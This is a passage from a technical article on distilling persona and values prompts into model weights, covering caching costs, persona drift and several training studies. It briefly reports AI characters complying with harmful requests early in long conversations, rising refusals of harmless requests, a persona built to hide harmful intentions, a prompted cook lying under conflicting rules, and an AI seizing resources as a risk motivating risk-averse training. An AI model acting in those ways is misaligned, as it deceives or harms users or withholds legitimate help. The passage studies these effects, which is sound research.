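| Storing a token, longer lifetime | 2.5 for 12 hours | 2 for 1 hour |
| Shortest prompt | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens on the newest models |

If reading the prompt took 279 of every 280 units of work, charging a tenth of the usual price for those units would cut the 280-fold saving to about 29-fold, and charging a fortieth would cut it to about 8-fold. Caching also shortens the wait for an answer, by up to 80% according to *Silent and Costly* (2026).

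Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A 6,000-token persona prompt costs 4.8 cents per request without caching and 0.12 cents with it, while a 500-token reply costs 2 cents. Caching cuts the prompt's share of the bill from about 70% to about 6%, so distillation can save little more.

The discount depends on how the developer uses the prompt. If a date or user's name near the beginning changes between requests, nothing after it matches the stored version. And if a persona gets one request every few hours, Anthropic's cache expires in between, so the developer pays the storage price each time, which is higher than the normal price.

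The minimum length for caching can make a shorter prompt more expensive. Suppose a prompt contains a 6,000-token persona and 900 tokens of other instructions. At OpenAI's usual rate, reading all 6,900 tokens from the cache costs as much as 690 uncached tokens. If the developer distills the persona and gets the same terms for the new model, the remaining 900 tokens are too few to cache and cost full price.

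### What a cached prompt still costs

Prices include the provider's margin, so counting operations gives a better idea of the underlying cost. The example below uses an illustrative model with eight billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8 key-value heads (the parts that produce keys and values) of size 128. It stores each number in two bytes.

According to the chip company MatX, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. Reading a 6,000-token prompt afresh therefore takes

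2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 6,000 = 9.6 × 10¹³ operations.

This leaves out the work of relating the prompt's tokens to one another, which would add about 10%.

With caching, the model skips this step but has to keep the keys and values in memory. They take up

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

per token, or about 0.79 gigabytes for the whole prompt. The model also uses them for every token it writes. At each layer, it compares the new token with all the stored keys and then takes a weighted sum of the stored values. For the prompt alone, this requires

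4 × 32 × 4,096 × 6,000 = 3.1 × 10⁹ operations,

on top of the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ that the token needs anyway. The cached prompt thus accounts for about 16% of the computation per generated token.

The effect on speed can be larger or smaller, because generation time usually depends on how fast the processor can move data, as imec's *What is your GPU* explains. Suppose a server writes 16 replies at once. For each new token, it reads the model's weights, about 16 gigabytes, once for all 16 replies. If it also reads the cached prompt separately for each reply, that adds 12.6 gigabytes, or 44% of the total data read. If its software reads the prompt once for all the replies, the prompt's share drops to about 5%.

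Sharing is possible when every user talks to the same ship's cook, but not when each user brings a different document. Eyuboglu and colleagues studied the second case, with documents of 100,000 tokens or more. On one processor, lengthening the context from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens cut the throughput of an eight-billion-parameter model by a factor of 77. Distillation therefore saves much more in this case than for one persona that all users share.

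### What each method costs to train

Training on a token takes about 6N operations, three times as many as reading it, because training also involves computing how to change the weights. The table shows the computation for ten million tokens of replies and the same eight-billion-parameter model, in units of 10¹⁷ operations. The figures are for a teacher that reads its prompt from a cache, and they exclude the small amount of extra computation needed to attend to that prompt.

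| Method | Writing the text | Separate teacher pass | Training the student | Total without writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-output fine-tuning | 1.6 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Logit matching, stored distributions | 1.6 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Logit matching, teacher runs during training | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| On-policy training | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

Running the teacher during training increases the compute needed by a third. Storing the teacher's distributions as it generates the text avoids this pass, but for ten million tokens it takes about 2.6 terabytes to store them in full, or 360 megabytes with Anshumann and colleagues' random sampling.

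On-policy training takes longer than the table suggests, although it appears to need no more compute than logit matching with a live teacher. The student generates text one token at a time, which makes poor use of a processor that can train on thousands of tokens at once. Off-policy methods generate text once and can reuse it for several passes, while on-policy training needs new text from the latest version of the student at every step, so each batch has to wait for the previous update.

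The time per training step also doesn't determine how long it takes to train a good student. In Kujanpää and colleagues' timed test, logit matching took longer per step than fine-tuning but reached a given score sooner.

Caching also reduces computation during training. Ten million tokens make 20,000 replies of 500 tokens each. If the teacher reread a 6,000-token prompt for each reply, the reading alone would take 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, three times the 6.4 × 10¹⁷ in the last rows of the table. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, stored the teacher's keys and values for the context and reused computation on the student's input. With a 4,000-token context, training ran 8.4 times as fast, used about a quarter of the peak memory and took 21.9 times fewer operations. Training time stayed almost constant as they lengthened the context from 500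 to 4,000 tokens.

Training times vary widely with the task. Prompt Baking often took five minutes, while Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors to store a long document so that the model could use it as well as if it were in the prompt. They suggest training at night, when the processors would otherwise be idle.

### When training pays for itself

Distillation breaks even when the number of requests equals the training cost divided by the saving per request. For ten million tokens with a teacher pass, and without the cost of writing the text, the training cost is 6.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the alternative is to read the prompt afresh each time, the break-even point is

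(6.4 × 10¹⁷) / (9.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 6,700 requests.

If the alternative is a cached prompt, the student saves only 3.1 × 10⁹ operations per generated token. That is 1.6 × 10¹² operations for a 500-token reply, and the break-even point rises to about 400,000 requests. A popular service could pass that in a day, but a persona with 1,000 requests a day would take more than a year.

Both figures are proportional to the amount of training text. Ye and colleagues' 6,400 responses, each at most 512 tokens long, total no more than 3.3 million tokens, which would cut the break-even point to a third. Training a LoRA adapter takes less compute than training all the weights, since the program can skip some calculations for the weights that stay fixed.

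The larger figure also depends on the unit chosen. Suppose a processor reads three terabytes per second and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training. Training then takes about 27 minutes. If the server reads the cached prompt separately for each reply, removing the prompt saves about 0.13 seconds of processor time per 500-token reply, and the total saved matches the training time after about 12,000 requests. If 16 replies share each reading of the prompt, this takes close to 200,000 requests. Caching therefore always weakens the case for distillation, by an amount that depends on the serving software.

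These estimates exclude the staff time needed to choose inputs and test the student. For a small model, that time may cost more than the computation.

### When the prompt changes

A developer can edit a prompt and see the result in the next request. If the prompt is cached, the only extra cost is storing the new version. Changing a distilled prompt means collecting new text, training again and repeating the tests, and the savings from each version have to cover the cost of training it. If the prompt changes every week, a distilled version needs about 57,000 requests a day to reach the break-even point of 400,000 requests against a cached prompt.

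Training the existing adapter further may save work, but it can erase what the adapter learned before. When Zheng and colleagues trained one adapter on 300 passages, one after another, it ended up scoring 0.6 out of 100 on questions about them. The original model scored 9.6 without seeing any passage, and separate adapters scored 50.1 when the researchers chose the right one for each question. A persona's new version usually overlaps with the old one, so less may be erased, but starting again from the original weights avoids the risk.

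*Doc-to-LoRA* avoids repeated training by using a network that generates adapters directly. On a set of short passages, the network took less than a tenth of a second per passage and reached 87% of the prompted model's score. Ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65%, though it would probably have overtaken the network with many more questions. The network must first be trained, which takes a lot of compute. It was trained on documents and questions about them, so its results may not carry over to personas.

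### One adapter for each persona

A service with many personas also has to store and run a trained version of the model for each one. Full copies of the example model take 16 gigabytes each, so a thousand personas would need 16 terabytes. An adapter for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model would take only about 0.34 gigabytes at the settings Zheng and colleagues used, which is less than half the memory of the cached 6,000-token prompt.

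Merging an adapter into the model's weights removes its extra computation, but that copy of the model can then serve only one persona. To serve several from one copy, the server has to apply a different adapter to each request in a batch. An adapter of this size adds only about 2% to the computation per token, but Eyuboglu and colleagues note that serving many users efficiently this way requires specialised software. Cached prompts work with ordinary serving software, which already keeps separate keys and values for each user.

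Adapters can also interfere with caching because they change the keys and values the model computes. A server can't reuse a conversation cached under one persona after switching to another. Zheng and colleagues solved this by having the original model read the input and turning the adapter on only for the reply. Their smaller student lost about 1.5 points on questions about stories and almost nothing on questions about short passages.

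## Persona prompts in long conversations

The effect of a persona prompt at the start of a conversation usually weakens as the conversation grows. This is known as persona drift. After fifty exchanges about recipes and cargo, a model prompted to be a ship's cook may sound like an ordinary assistant again, even though the prompt is still in its context. Distillation might prevent this by training the persona into the model's weights, which act on every token however long the conversation gets.

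### How personas fade

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own prompt. To measure drift from the prompt, they returned to each round and replaced the other speaker's message with a test question. For example, one prompt told the model to reply in French. The test question asked what it does in London as a tourist, and a short program checked the language of the answer. Llama-2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds and gradually adopted the other speaker's instructions.

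They suspected that the model was paying less attention to the prompt. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the prompt stayed almost constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This shows that the two effects occur together but doesn't establish that one causes the other.

Recent models also drift from their personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD talking to a friend. Judge models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The average rating fell from 27.5 in the first four of 28 messages to 7.6 in the last four. Repeating the full persona prompt at intervals slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%. That decline slowed by 87% when another model wrote a specific correction each time the persona slipped. Evaluations of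 a distilled persona should therefore compare it with these remedies as well as with a single prompt.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fictional characters on seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The characters' knowledge and style faded, faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they interviewed the character. The replies became more like those of the same model without a persona. This favours training, because if a model falls back on its default behaviour, changing that default should reduce the drift.

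But default behaviour can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models without a system prompt moved away from their trained assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, though only slightly in coding and writing. *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in 17 of 23 models during long coding sessions.

Direct evidence on trained personas is limited. Bhargava and colleagues trained personas into a model, and these stayed nearly constant on the benchmark by Li and colleagues. *EduPersona* (2025) reports that student characters trained into LoRA adapters kept their traits for ten turns after the prompt was removed. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned models on transcripts of real public meetings. Compared with prompting alone, this made the simulated speakers much more recognisable, but it did not consistently make them steadier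 from the start of a meeting to the end. The models saw only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so this was a weak test of long contexts.

### Should the student drift too?

Suppose the teacher, prompted to play the cook, says "aye" in 60% of its first replies but only 20% of its thirtieth replies. A student that still says it in 60% of its thirtieth replies is more consistent than the teacher, which can be judged in two ways.

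By the definition of context distillation, it has made an error, because the prompted model drifts. The difference in "aye" alone adds

0.2 log(0.2 / 0.6) + 0.8 log(0.8 / 0.4) ≈ 0.33 nats

to the forward KL for that reply. The error can matter in practice, because a developer who approved the prompted model has not tested a steadier one. In the experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models playing a character were at first more willing to answer harmful requests than the same models without one, and they refused more often as the character faded. A student that never drifts might keep the villain's willingness along with his voice.

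The other answer is that the student has succeeded, because the developer wrote the prompt to get a ship's cook and the teacher fails to follow that prompt when it drifts. Bhargava and colleagues take this view and call the student's departure from the prompted model desirable.

Both answers are reasonable, but they imply different targets. A developer who wants a steady character should choose a steady target, since accidental steadiness may not last in other conversations. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) describes one way to do this. The student answers after the full conversation, while the teacher scores that answer from a clean context. For a persona, the teacher could be given the prompt and a short summary of the conversation, though the summary might leave out something the cook should remember. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*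 (2025) instead rewards consistency directly.

### What single-turn training leaves out

Much of the training described so far used one user input and one response per example. The loss is then never computed on the thirtieth reply of a conversation, so it does not constrain that reply, whether the targets are single tokens or full distributions. On-policy training has the same limitation if every response starts a new conversation, because the student is trained to recover from errors within a reply but not to continue from a long history of its own replies.

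The table shows what each kind of training data would teach the student about "aye" in the thirtieth reply.

| Training data | Target in the thirtieth reply |
|---|---|
| Single replies | None |
| The teacher's long conversations | 20% |
| The student's long conversations, teacher reads the same history | Depends on the student's earlier replies |
| The student's long conversations, teacher reads a clean context | About 60% |

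A student trained on single replies may well generalise to 60%, as the baked personas seem to have done, but the loss does not require it. Personas fade faster during practical tasks, so training only on interviews with the cook would also miss the harder case.

### OSPD: a long profile for the teacher, a short one for the student

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) trains on whole conversations. The teacher gets a character profile of about 2,000 tokens covering identity, personality, knowledge, style and history. At test time, the student still gets a description of about 100 tokens with the character's name and main traits, so this is partial context distillation.

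The student, Qwen2.5-7B with a LoRA adapter, talks to another model that mostly chats but sometimes asks about details in the profile. Training has two stages. In the first, conversations last 20 turns and the student receives a 500-token summary of all five parts of the profile. In the second, they last 40 turns and the student receives only the identity and personality parts. Xu and colleagues call this progressive trait masking. A judge model discards conversations in which the student falls too far out of character.

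The teacher scores every token the student writes. Its own weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The loss blends the two directions of KL according to the teacher's entropy H at each position:

a = σ( (H − μ) / τ )

L(OSPD) = Σₜ [ (1 − a) × reverse KL + a × forward KL ].

Here μ is the average entropy in the batch, τ sets how sharply the loss switches, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. In role-play, the teacher's entropy clustered around 0.31 nats for words specific to the character and 2.15 for generic ones. If μ is halfway between these values and τ is 1, a is 0.28 for character-specific words and 0.72 for generic ones. The student therefore learns mainly from reverse KL where the profile determines the next word, and mainly from forward KL where many words would fit. The total loss also includes the ordinary fine-tuning loss on character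 dialogues, with a weight of 0.5.

The main test was CharacterBench, in which a judge model scores role-play from 1 to 5. The internalization ratio is a model's score with the brief description divided by its score with the full profile. The last column gives the gap recovered, calculated from the original model's two scores.

| Method | Brief description | Full profile | Internalization ratio | Gap recovered |
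|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.91 | 3.81 | 0.76 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.00 | 4.23 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Off-policy distillation from a 72B model | 3.27 | 4.25 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 4.35 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| OSPD | 3.51 | 4.08 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The ratio measures how little a trained model still depends on the full profile, not how closely it matches the original prompted model. It can rise because the model scores worse with the profile, but this explains only a small part of OSPD's lead, since dividing 3.51 by the fine-tuned model's 4.23 would still give 0.83. The ratio of 0.86 also doesn't reflect the OSPD student's score being 0.30 points below that of the original model with the full profile.

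The name "internalization" is also misleading for this test. Xu and colleagues tested the student only on characters absent from its training data, so it had never trained on their profiles. It had learned to play a character well from a short description, perhaps using what the base model had already learned from books. That ability is useful for a service with thousands of characters, but the result is weak evidence about storing one long persona in the weights.

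The fine-tuning result also needs careful interpretation, because the training dialogues were "conditioned" on the full profile and it is unclear whether the profile stayed in the model's input. The gain was large with the profile and tiny without it, which suggests that the profile did stay in the input. If so, the baseline was not context distillation, and its low score is weak evidence about how well sampled-output fine-tuning works.

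Ablations of OSPD provide the best evidence on where the training text should come from. Switching to off-policy conversations lowered the score from 3.51 to 3.29, while using only forward KL lowered it to 3.37 and using only reverse KL lowered it to 3.38. The source of the conversations therefore mattered more than the KL direction, though Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. OSPD also took 4.4 times as long to train as fine-tuning.

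OSPD also drifted less as conversations got longer. On a 100-point measure of consistency with the profile, its score fell from 88.2 in 10-turn conversations to 83.0 in 60-turn ones. The fine-tuned model fell from 82.0 to 60.0, the reinforcement-learning model fell from 86.0 to 74.0, and off-policy distillation lost 16.5 points. The comparison did not include the original model prompted with the full profile, so it is unclear whether the OSPD student drifted less than a prompted model.

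### A character with an unusual name

OSPD's short description always includes the character's name, which can be hard to learn without any prompt. Suppose the ship's cook is called Tarrabuck. When asked who he is, the prompted teacher writes "I'm Tarrabuck", while the unprompted student writes "I'm an AI assistant". Suppose also that after "I'm", the teacher gives "Tar", the first piece of the name, a probability of 0.99, and the student gives it a probability of one in a million.

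If the teacher writes the training text, the text contains the name. Sampled-output fine-tuning then has a loss of 13.8 nats at "Tar", the first token of the name, and strongly raises that token's probability. Logit matching with forward KL has almost the same effect, and both methods then train the student to produce the rest of the name.

If the student writes the text, it will almost never produce the name. Even if all 6,400 responses in a training run answered this question, the chance that "Tar" appeared at least once would be about 0.6%. What the student learns then depends on the loss. Suppose the student gives nearly all its probability to "an" and the teacher gives "an" 0.01. The gradient on the logit of "Tar" is −0.99 with forward KL and about −0.00002 with reverse KL. Methods that use only the sampled token do no better than reverse KL, because they barely raise the probability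 of a token the student almost never writes.

The difficulty comes from combining student-generated text with reverse KL. Forward KL over the full vocabulary would teach "Tar" after "I'm" even if the student had never written it. Once the student started writing "Tar", the teacher's probabilities could train it on what comes next. A long name would take longer to learn, like the random codes in the experiments by Cho and colleagues.

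Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-OPD*, ran into this problem when they tried to teach a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model to call itself "EdgeRunner AI", after their company. They used a one-paragraph prompt and reverse KL estimated from sampled tokens. Their method makes two changes to on-policy training.

The first is guided rollouts. The student generates half of the training responses with the prompt in context, so the name appears in the text. It then trains on those responses without the prompt.

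The second is an evidence mask, which selects the tokens to train on. For each token y after prefix s, the teacher computes its probability with and without the prompt c:

e = log p(y | c, s) − log p(y | s).

The student trains only on tokens with a positive e, which are those the prompt made more likely. In the cook's answer, "Tar" would have an e of about 13.8, while a word that the prompt did not affect would have an e of zero and be excluded.

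The table shows the best percentage for each measure during training. Ranges cover results with the prompt in the system message and in the user's message. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, a school competition.

| Training | Gives the right name | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 53.1 |
| On-policy, unguided | 0 | 51.7 |
| Unguided, tokens weighted by evidence | 0 | 55.0 |
| Guided, all tokens | 56.2–66.7 | 54.4–58.3 |
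| Guided, tokens weighted by evidence | 62.5 | 56.9 |
| Guided, evidence mask | 54.2–58.3 | 55.0–57.5 |
| Guided, evidence mask and penalty for changing the model | 52.1–56.2 | 53.3–55.6 |

The model never learned the name without guidance, but used it more than half the time with guidance. The mask did not raise the rate further, and training on every token gave the highest score. Each test had about fifty or sixty answers, so the differences between guided versions could be due to chance.

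The mask showed more clearly where the signal lies. When Lazaridis and colleagues trained only on tokens with positive evidence, the final model gave the right name 50% of the time. This fell to 0% when they trained only on tokens with negative evidence or only on those with evidence near zero. The positive group contained about 65% of all tokens, so it was not just a small set of name tokens.

Guided rollouts also weaken the claim that the student should generate its own text. The student's weights produce the guided text with the prompt, just as the teacher's weights do in the basic procedure, so the missing name was fixed by returning to prompted text. Lazaridis and colleagues did not test forward KL on unguided text or the simplest alternative, which is fine-tuning on stored answers from the prompted teacher. Most of their results come from single training runs, and they tested direct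 questions rather than long conversations.

### Voice, biography and conduct

A persona prompt usually sets a voice, a biography and some rules of conduct, and the best training method may differ for each. Xu and colleagues found that when the untrained model had only the brief description, its scores on a 100-point scale fell by 5.2 points for identity, 12.8 for personality, 18.3 for style, 25.7 for history and 28.5 for knowledge.

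The evidence modestly favours training a persona's voice on the student's own long conversations. OSPD beat fine-tuning by 6.4 percentage points on a test of style and drifted less, although the possible flaw in the fine-tuning baseline also applies to this result. Reverse KL alone is still risky if the voice needs words the student rarely uses, as in the Spanish experiment by Piskorz and colleagues. No experiment here compares training on single tokens with training on full distributions for a voice in long conversations.

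Logit matching with forward KL is the better choice for biographical facts, provided the training text contains them. The evidence is mainly the document experiments by Kujanpää and colleagues, and the unusual name shows why the text has to contain the facts. Biography matters more in long conversations, because a character who forgets his past may invent a new one. When Xu and colleagues let the student see the history section during training instead of hiding it, consistency fell by 0.3 points in 10-turn conversations and by 3.5 in 60-turn ones. The share of 60-turn conversations with a contradictory backstory rose from 8% to 23%.

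None of these experiments shows which objective works best for conduct. The tests of OSPD and EDGE-OPD do not measure whether a character keeps refusing what it should. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests rose over long conversations, but when users mostly interviewed the character, refusals of harmless requests rose too. For example, one character explained how to stage a massacre for a television show when asked at the start of a conversation, but refused after 102 rounds. A developer distilling the cook would need to ask about the captain's illness both early and late in a long conversation, and check what the cook says separately from whether it still sounds like the cook.

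## Long values prompts and constitutions

Most clauses of a values prompt are irrelevant to a given conversation, whereas a character's voice shows in nearly every reply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written for the company's general-access models, is a long values text. A student can pick up the general tone of such a text and still fail in the rare conversation where the right answer depends on a single clause.

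### Clauses that rarely apply

If a clause applies to one conversation in 1,000, a developer who samples 10,000 ordinary user inputs will get about ten relevant examples. The count varies by chance, so in a constitution with 100 such clauses, about one will get three examples or fewer.

The student learns more from each of those ten conversations with logit matching, but it learns nothing about the clause from the other 9,990 under either objective. Training on answers the student writes doesn't fix this, because the questions stay the same.

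Ordinary testing can also miss the clause, because a test set of 500 randomly chosen conversations has a 61% chance of containing none where it applies.

A developer can fix this by writing inputs for each clause. Writing 50 inputs for each of 100 clauses gives 5,000 in total, and every clause gets at least 50 examples instead of about five. The new mix of questions can affect how the student generalises, even though the teacher answers each question as it would have before. If every training question about illness concerns the captain, the ship's cook may learn to avoid the subject of illness altogether. The inputs should include near misses, such as questions about a passenger's fever or the captain's supper.

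### Clauses that conflict

Suppose the cook's prompt tells him to be honest with passengers and never to discuss the captain's illness, and a passenger asks whether the captain is well. The prompted teacher might decline to answer 70% of the time, lie 20% and reveal the illness 10%. Logit matching trains the student towards the same rates, including the rate of lying. A developer who works with sampled text can delete the bad answers or have a model rewrite them, as Bai and colleagues did in the supervised stage of Constitutional AI.

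Conflicts between clauses also make the coverage problem worse. A constitution with 50 clauses has 1,225 pairs. Most pairs never clash, but those that do need their own examples. A conversation in which two rare clauses both apply may be much rarer than one in 1,000.

A teacher can also misapply a clause that doesn't conflict with any other. For example, it may treat a rule against helping with violence as a rule against discussing violence, and a student that closely matches the teacher will copy the mistake. Developers can usually tell when a persona's voice is wrong, but a misapplied clause is harder to notice because the answer may still be fluent and polite.

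### A values prompt without clauses

Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. For the first case of context distillation, two of them wrote a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 conversations in which an assistant gives polite and accurate answers. The prompt states no principles, and none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request.

For training, they placed this prompt before text from existing sources. Half was general text of the kind used in pretraining, and half was questions and answers from Stack Exchange, with the answers labelled as the assistant's. Each sequence had about 1,500 tokens after the prompt. They ran a 52-billion-parameter model on these sequences and stored its 50 highest log-probabilities at every position. They then trained models of all sizes on this data, so only the largest student was a copy of its teacher.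 They used forward KL and pooled the tokens outside the top 50 into one category to limit truncation bias.

The toxicity test used 500 sentence openings labelled toxic and 500 labelled non-toxic. An automatic detector scored 25 sampled continuations of each. On the non-toxic openings, prompting and distillation reduced toxicity by similar amounts. On the toxic ones, larger reductions appeared only in models with at least about 12 billion parameters, where the two methods again performed similarly.

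The comparison with the original model makes both prompting and distillation look better than they are, because the prompted and distilled models were also asked to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way, while the original model received only the sentence. The comparison between prompting and distillation is fairer because both used the same wording.

Contractors slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one. They talked with pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest response, picking the prompted model about 53% of the time. The distilled models won 46% of their comparisons at both 13 and 52 billion parameters. That is about as well as models given a much shorter prompt, with only one example conversation, which won 44% and 47% against models with the full prompt. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation lost something.

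Although the prompt contained no refusals, it also improved the models' choices between harmful and harmless answers on about 200 comparison questions written for the study. The models seem to have inferred a general character from the examples. Such a character affects many predictions, so corpus text was probably enough to distill it. The result gives less reason to expect corpus text to distill a clause that matters only when someone asks about the captain.

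### Preference training on a written character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas. Some personas are defined by their manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Others are defined by their values, including one that puts the flourishing of humanity first and one that hides harmful intentions behind helpful advice.

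They wrote several user inputs for every statement, and a language model used these as examples to generate many more, which they report greatly reduced the data the method needed. A teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered each input with the constitution in its prompt, and the student answered without it. The students were open models with four to eight billion parameters, so teacher and student had different weights.

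Plain imitation would train the student on the teacher's answers alone. Maiya and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs. Let y⁺ be the teacher's answer, y⁻ the student's original answer, q the student during training and q₀ the student before it. The loss is

L = − log σ( β [ log ( q(y⁺) / q₀(y⁺) ) − log ( q(y⁻) / q₀(y⁻) ) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Training raises the probability of the teacher's answer relative to the student's old answer. This directly discourages the default assistant voice, which imitation only crowds out.

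The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even if the teacher's answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the student's old answer falls by a larger factor. Maiya and colleagues therefore added a small amount of the ordinary imitation loss. They also added a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Preference training has a different optimum as well. If P(y) is the probability of an answer under the prompted teacher, then with unlimited pairs the loss above is lowest when

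q(y) is proportional to q₀(y) × [ P(y) / q₀(y) ]^(1/β).

With β = 1, this gives q(y) = P(y), an exact copy of the teacher. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. In the tea example, the teacher gives "Aye" six times the untrained student's probability, "Sure" half and "First" a third. Six to the tenth power is about 60 million, so a student at this optimum would say "Aye" almost every time. The two extra terms and the limited length of training restrict how far the student moves toward this optimum, but the loss itself favours an exaggerated character over a faithful copy.

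In the second stage, the trained student generated text about itself. It wrote 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, one of which asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with another copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 texts. This stage was meant to let the model fill in details of the character that the ten statements leave out.

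A test of whether the character held used 500 ordinary inputs, with added instructions telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A separate classifier then predicted the persona from each answer. Models with the constitution in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while the trained models stayed recognisable more often.

In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its ordinary voice, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1.

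| Student | After preference training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

This test resembles the case of a cook who has opened with "Sure" and must get back into character. The second stage clearly helped. But the comparison has no student trained on the same amount of other in-character text, so some of the gain could come from extra in-character training, whatever its subject. Maiya and colleagues also did not compare preference training with plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

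The classifier detects speaking style, which is only part of what a values prompt should change. When a user asked where to buy steroids, every persona shown declined to help directly, one gently, one sarcastically and one with a comparison to rivers carving stone. The result is good evidence that training can establish a voice more firmly than a prompt does, but weaker evidence about whether a model will follow a rule that changes the content of its answers.

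### An attitude to risk

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, distilled a constitution whose effect on decisions is easy to score. They wanted models to be averse to risk with their own resources. An AI of this kind would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on seizing far more, so people could afford to pay it to cooperate. The constitution defines the value of gaining x dollars as

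u(x) = − e^(−0.01x).

A coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 by this formula, so the model should choose a guaranteed $40 over the coin flip. But it should also choose a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5.

The student answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to take a better-paid but less secure job. None of the questions listed gambles with explicit probabilities, as the test does. A frozen copy of the student with the constitution in its prompt scored each sampled token, and training used reverse KL estimated from those tokens. Over 500 steps, the student wrote 64,000 answers of up to 512 tokens.

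The three baselines came from earlier work and were trained on low-stakes questions in the same format as the test. The first used ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers. The second replaced 300 of these with questions where several options were equally good. The third used direct preference optimisation on 600 pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the option that the formula favours, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

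| Model | Original | Prompted teacher | Best distilled student | Worked answers | With ties | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 84.6% | 53.7% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 65.6% | 59.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 85.8% | 39.3% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 47.3% | 88.6% | 13.0% |

The Gemma students recovered 98% and 104% of the gap, but the Qwen students recovered only 23% and 31%. No baseline was best on every model. The prompted teachers chose wrongly on 12 to 15% of questions, so even a student that copied its teacher perfectly would have misapplied the constitution that often.

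Dhoot and colleagues tried twelve versions of the constitution and report the best one for each model, but ran each baseline only once. They acknowledge that this favours distillation. With the least effective version, Gemma-4-31B scored 45%, half the figure in the table. The baselines were also trained on answers written without this constitution, so the experiment does not show how well fine-tuning on the prompted teacher's text would have worked.

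The wording of the constitution made a large difference. Some versions state a trait as part of the model's identity ("I am risk-averse"), and others give a procedure for decisions that involve resources. For Gemma-4-31B, identity statements led to 83% and procedures to 56% in otherwise identical versions. Identity statements worked better on average for all four models. Worked examples usually made the results worse.

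A student's token-level match with its teacher was a poor predictor of its decisions. At the end of training, the average reverse KL for the students in the table was 0.012 nats per token for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.021 for Gemma-4-31B. The Qwen student matched its teacher more closely by this measure but recovered less than a third of the behaviour.

The amount of training also mattered. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply. The system-prompt runs by Ye and colleagues used at most 3.3 million tokens, so a developer who stopped at that point might have concluded that the method had failed.

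Some clauses transferred better than others. Under one clause, the model is not timid and accepts plainly good bets. On questions where the favourable gamble was the right choice, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 82% to 62%, while both kinds of fine-tuning on worked answers raised it above 96%. Under another clause, the model must write out its calculation before choosing. When the researchers changed the test format, the student whose score had fallen answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question testing for excess caution.

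A third clause limits the caution to the model's own resources, but the best Gemma-4-12B student still made the risk-averse choice in 57% of decisions about a user's money, up from 23% before training. Training passed on the general caution more reliably than the constitution's limits on it.

On a separate set of questions, all four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which was unintended. Their general knowledge scores hardly changed.

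### Nonsense questions as a test of honesty

Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of who writes the training text. The AI company's researchers shortened and adapted Anthropic's constitution and put it in the prompt of the teacher, a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B. The user inputs came from a safety dataset and concerned violence, privacy violations and help with crimes. The student wrote the answers in one version of the experiment, and the teacher wrote them in the other.

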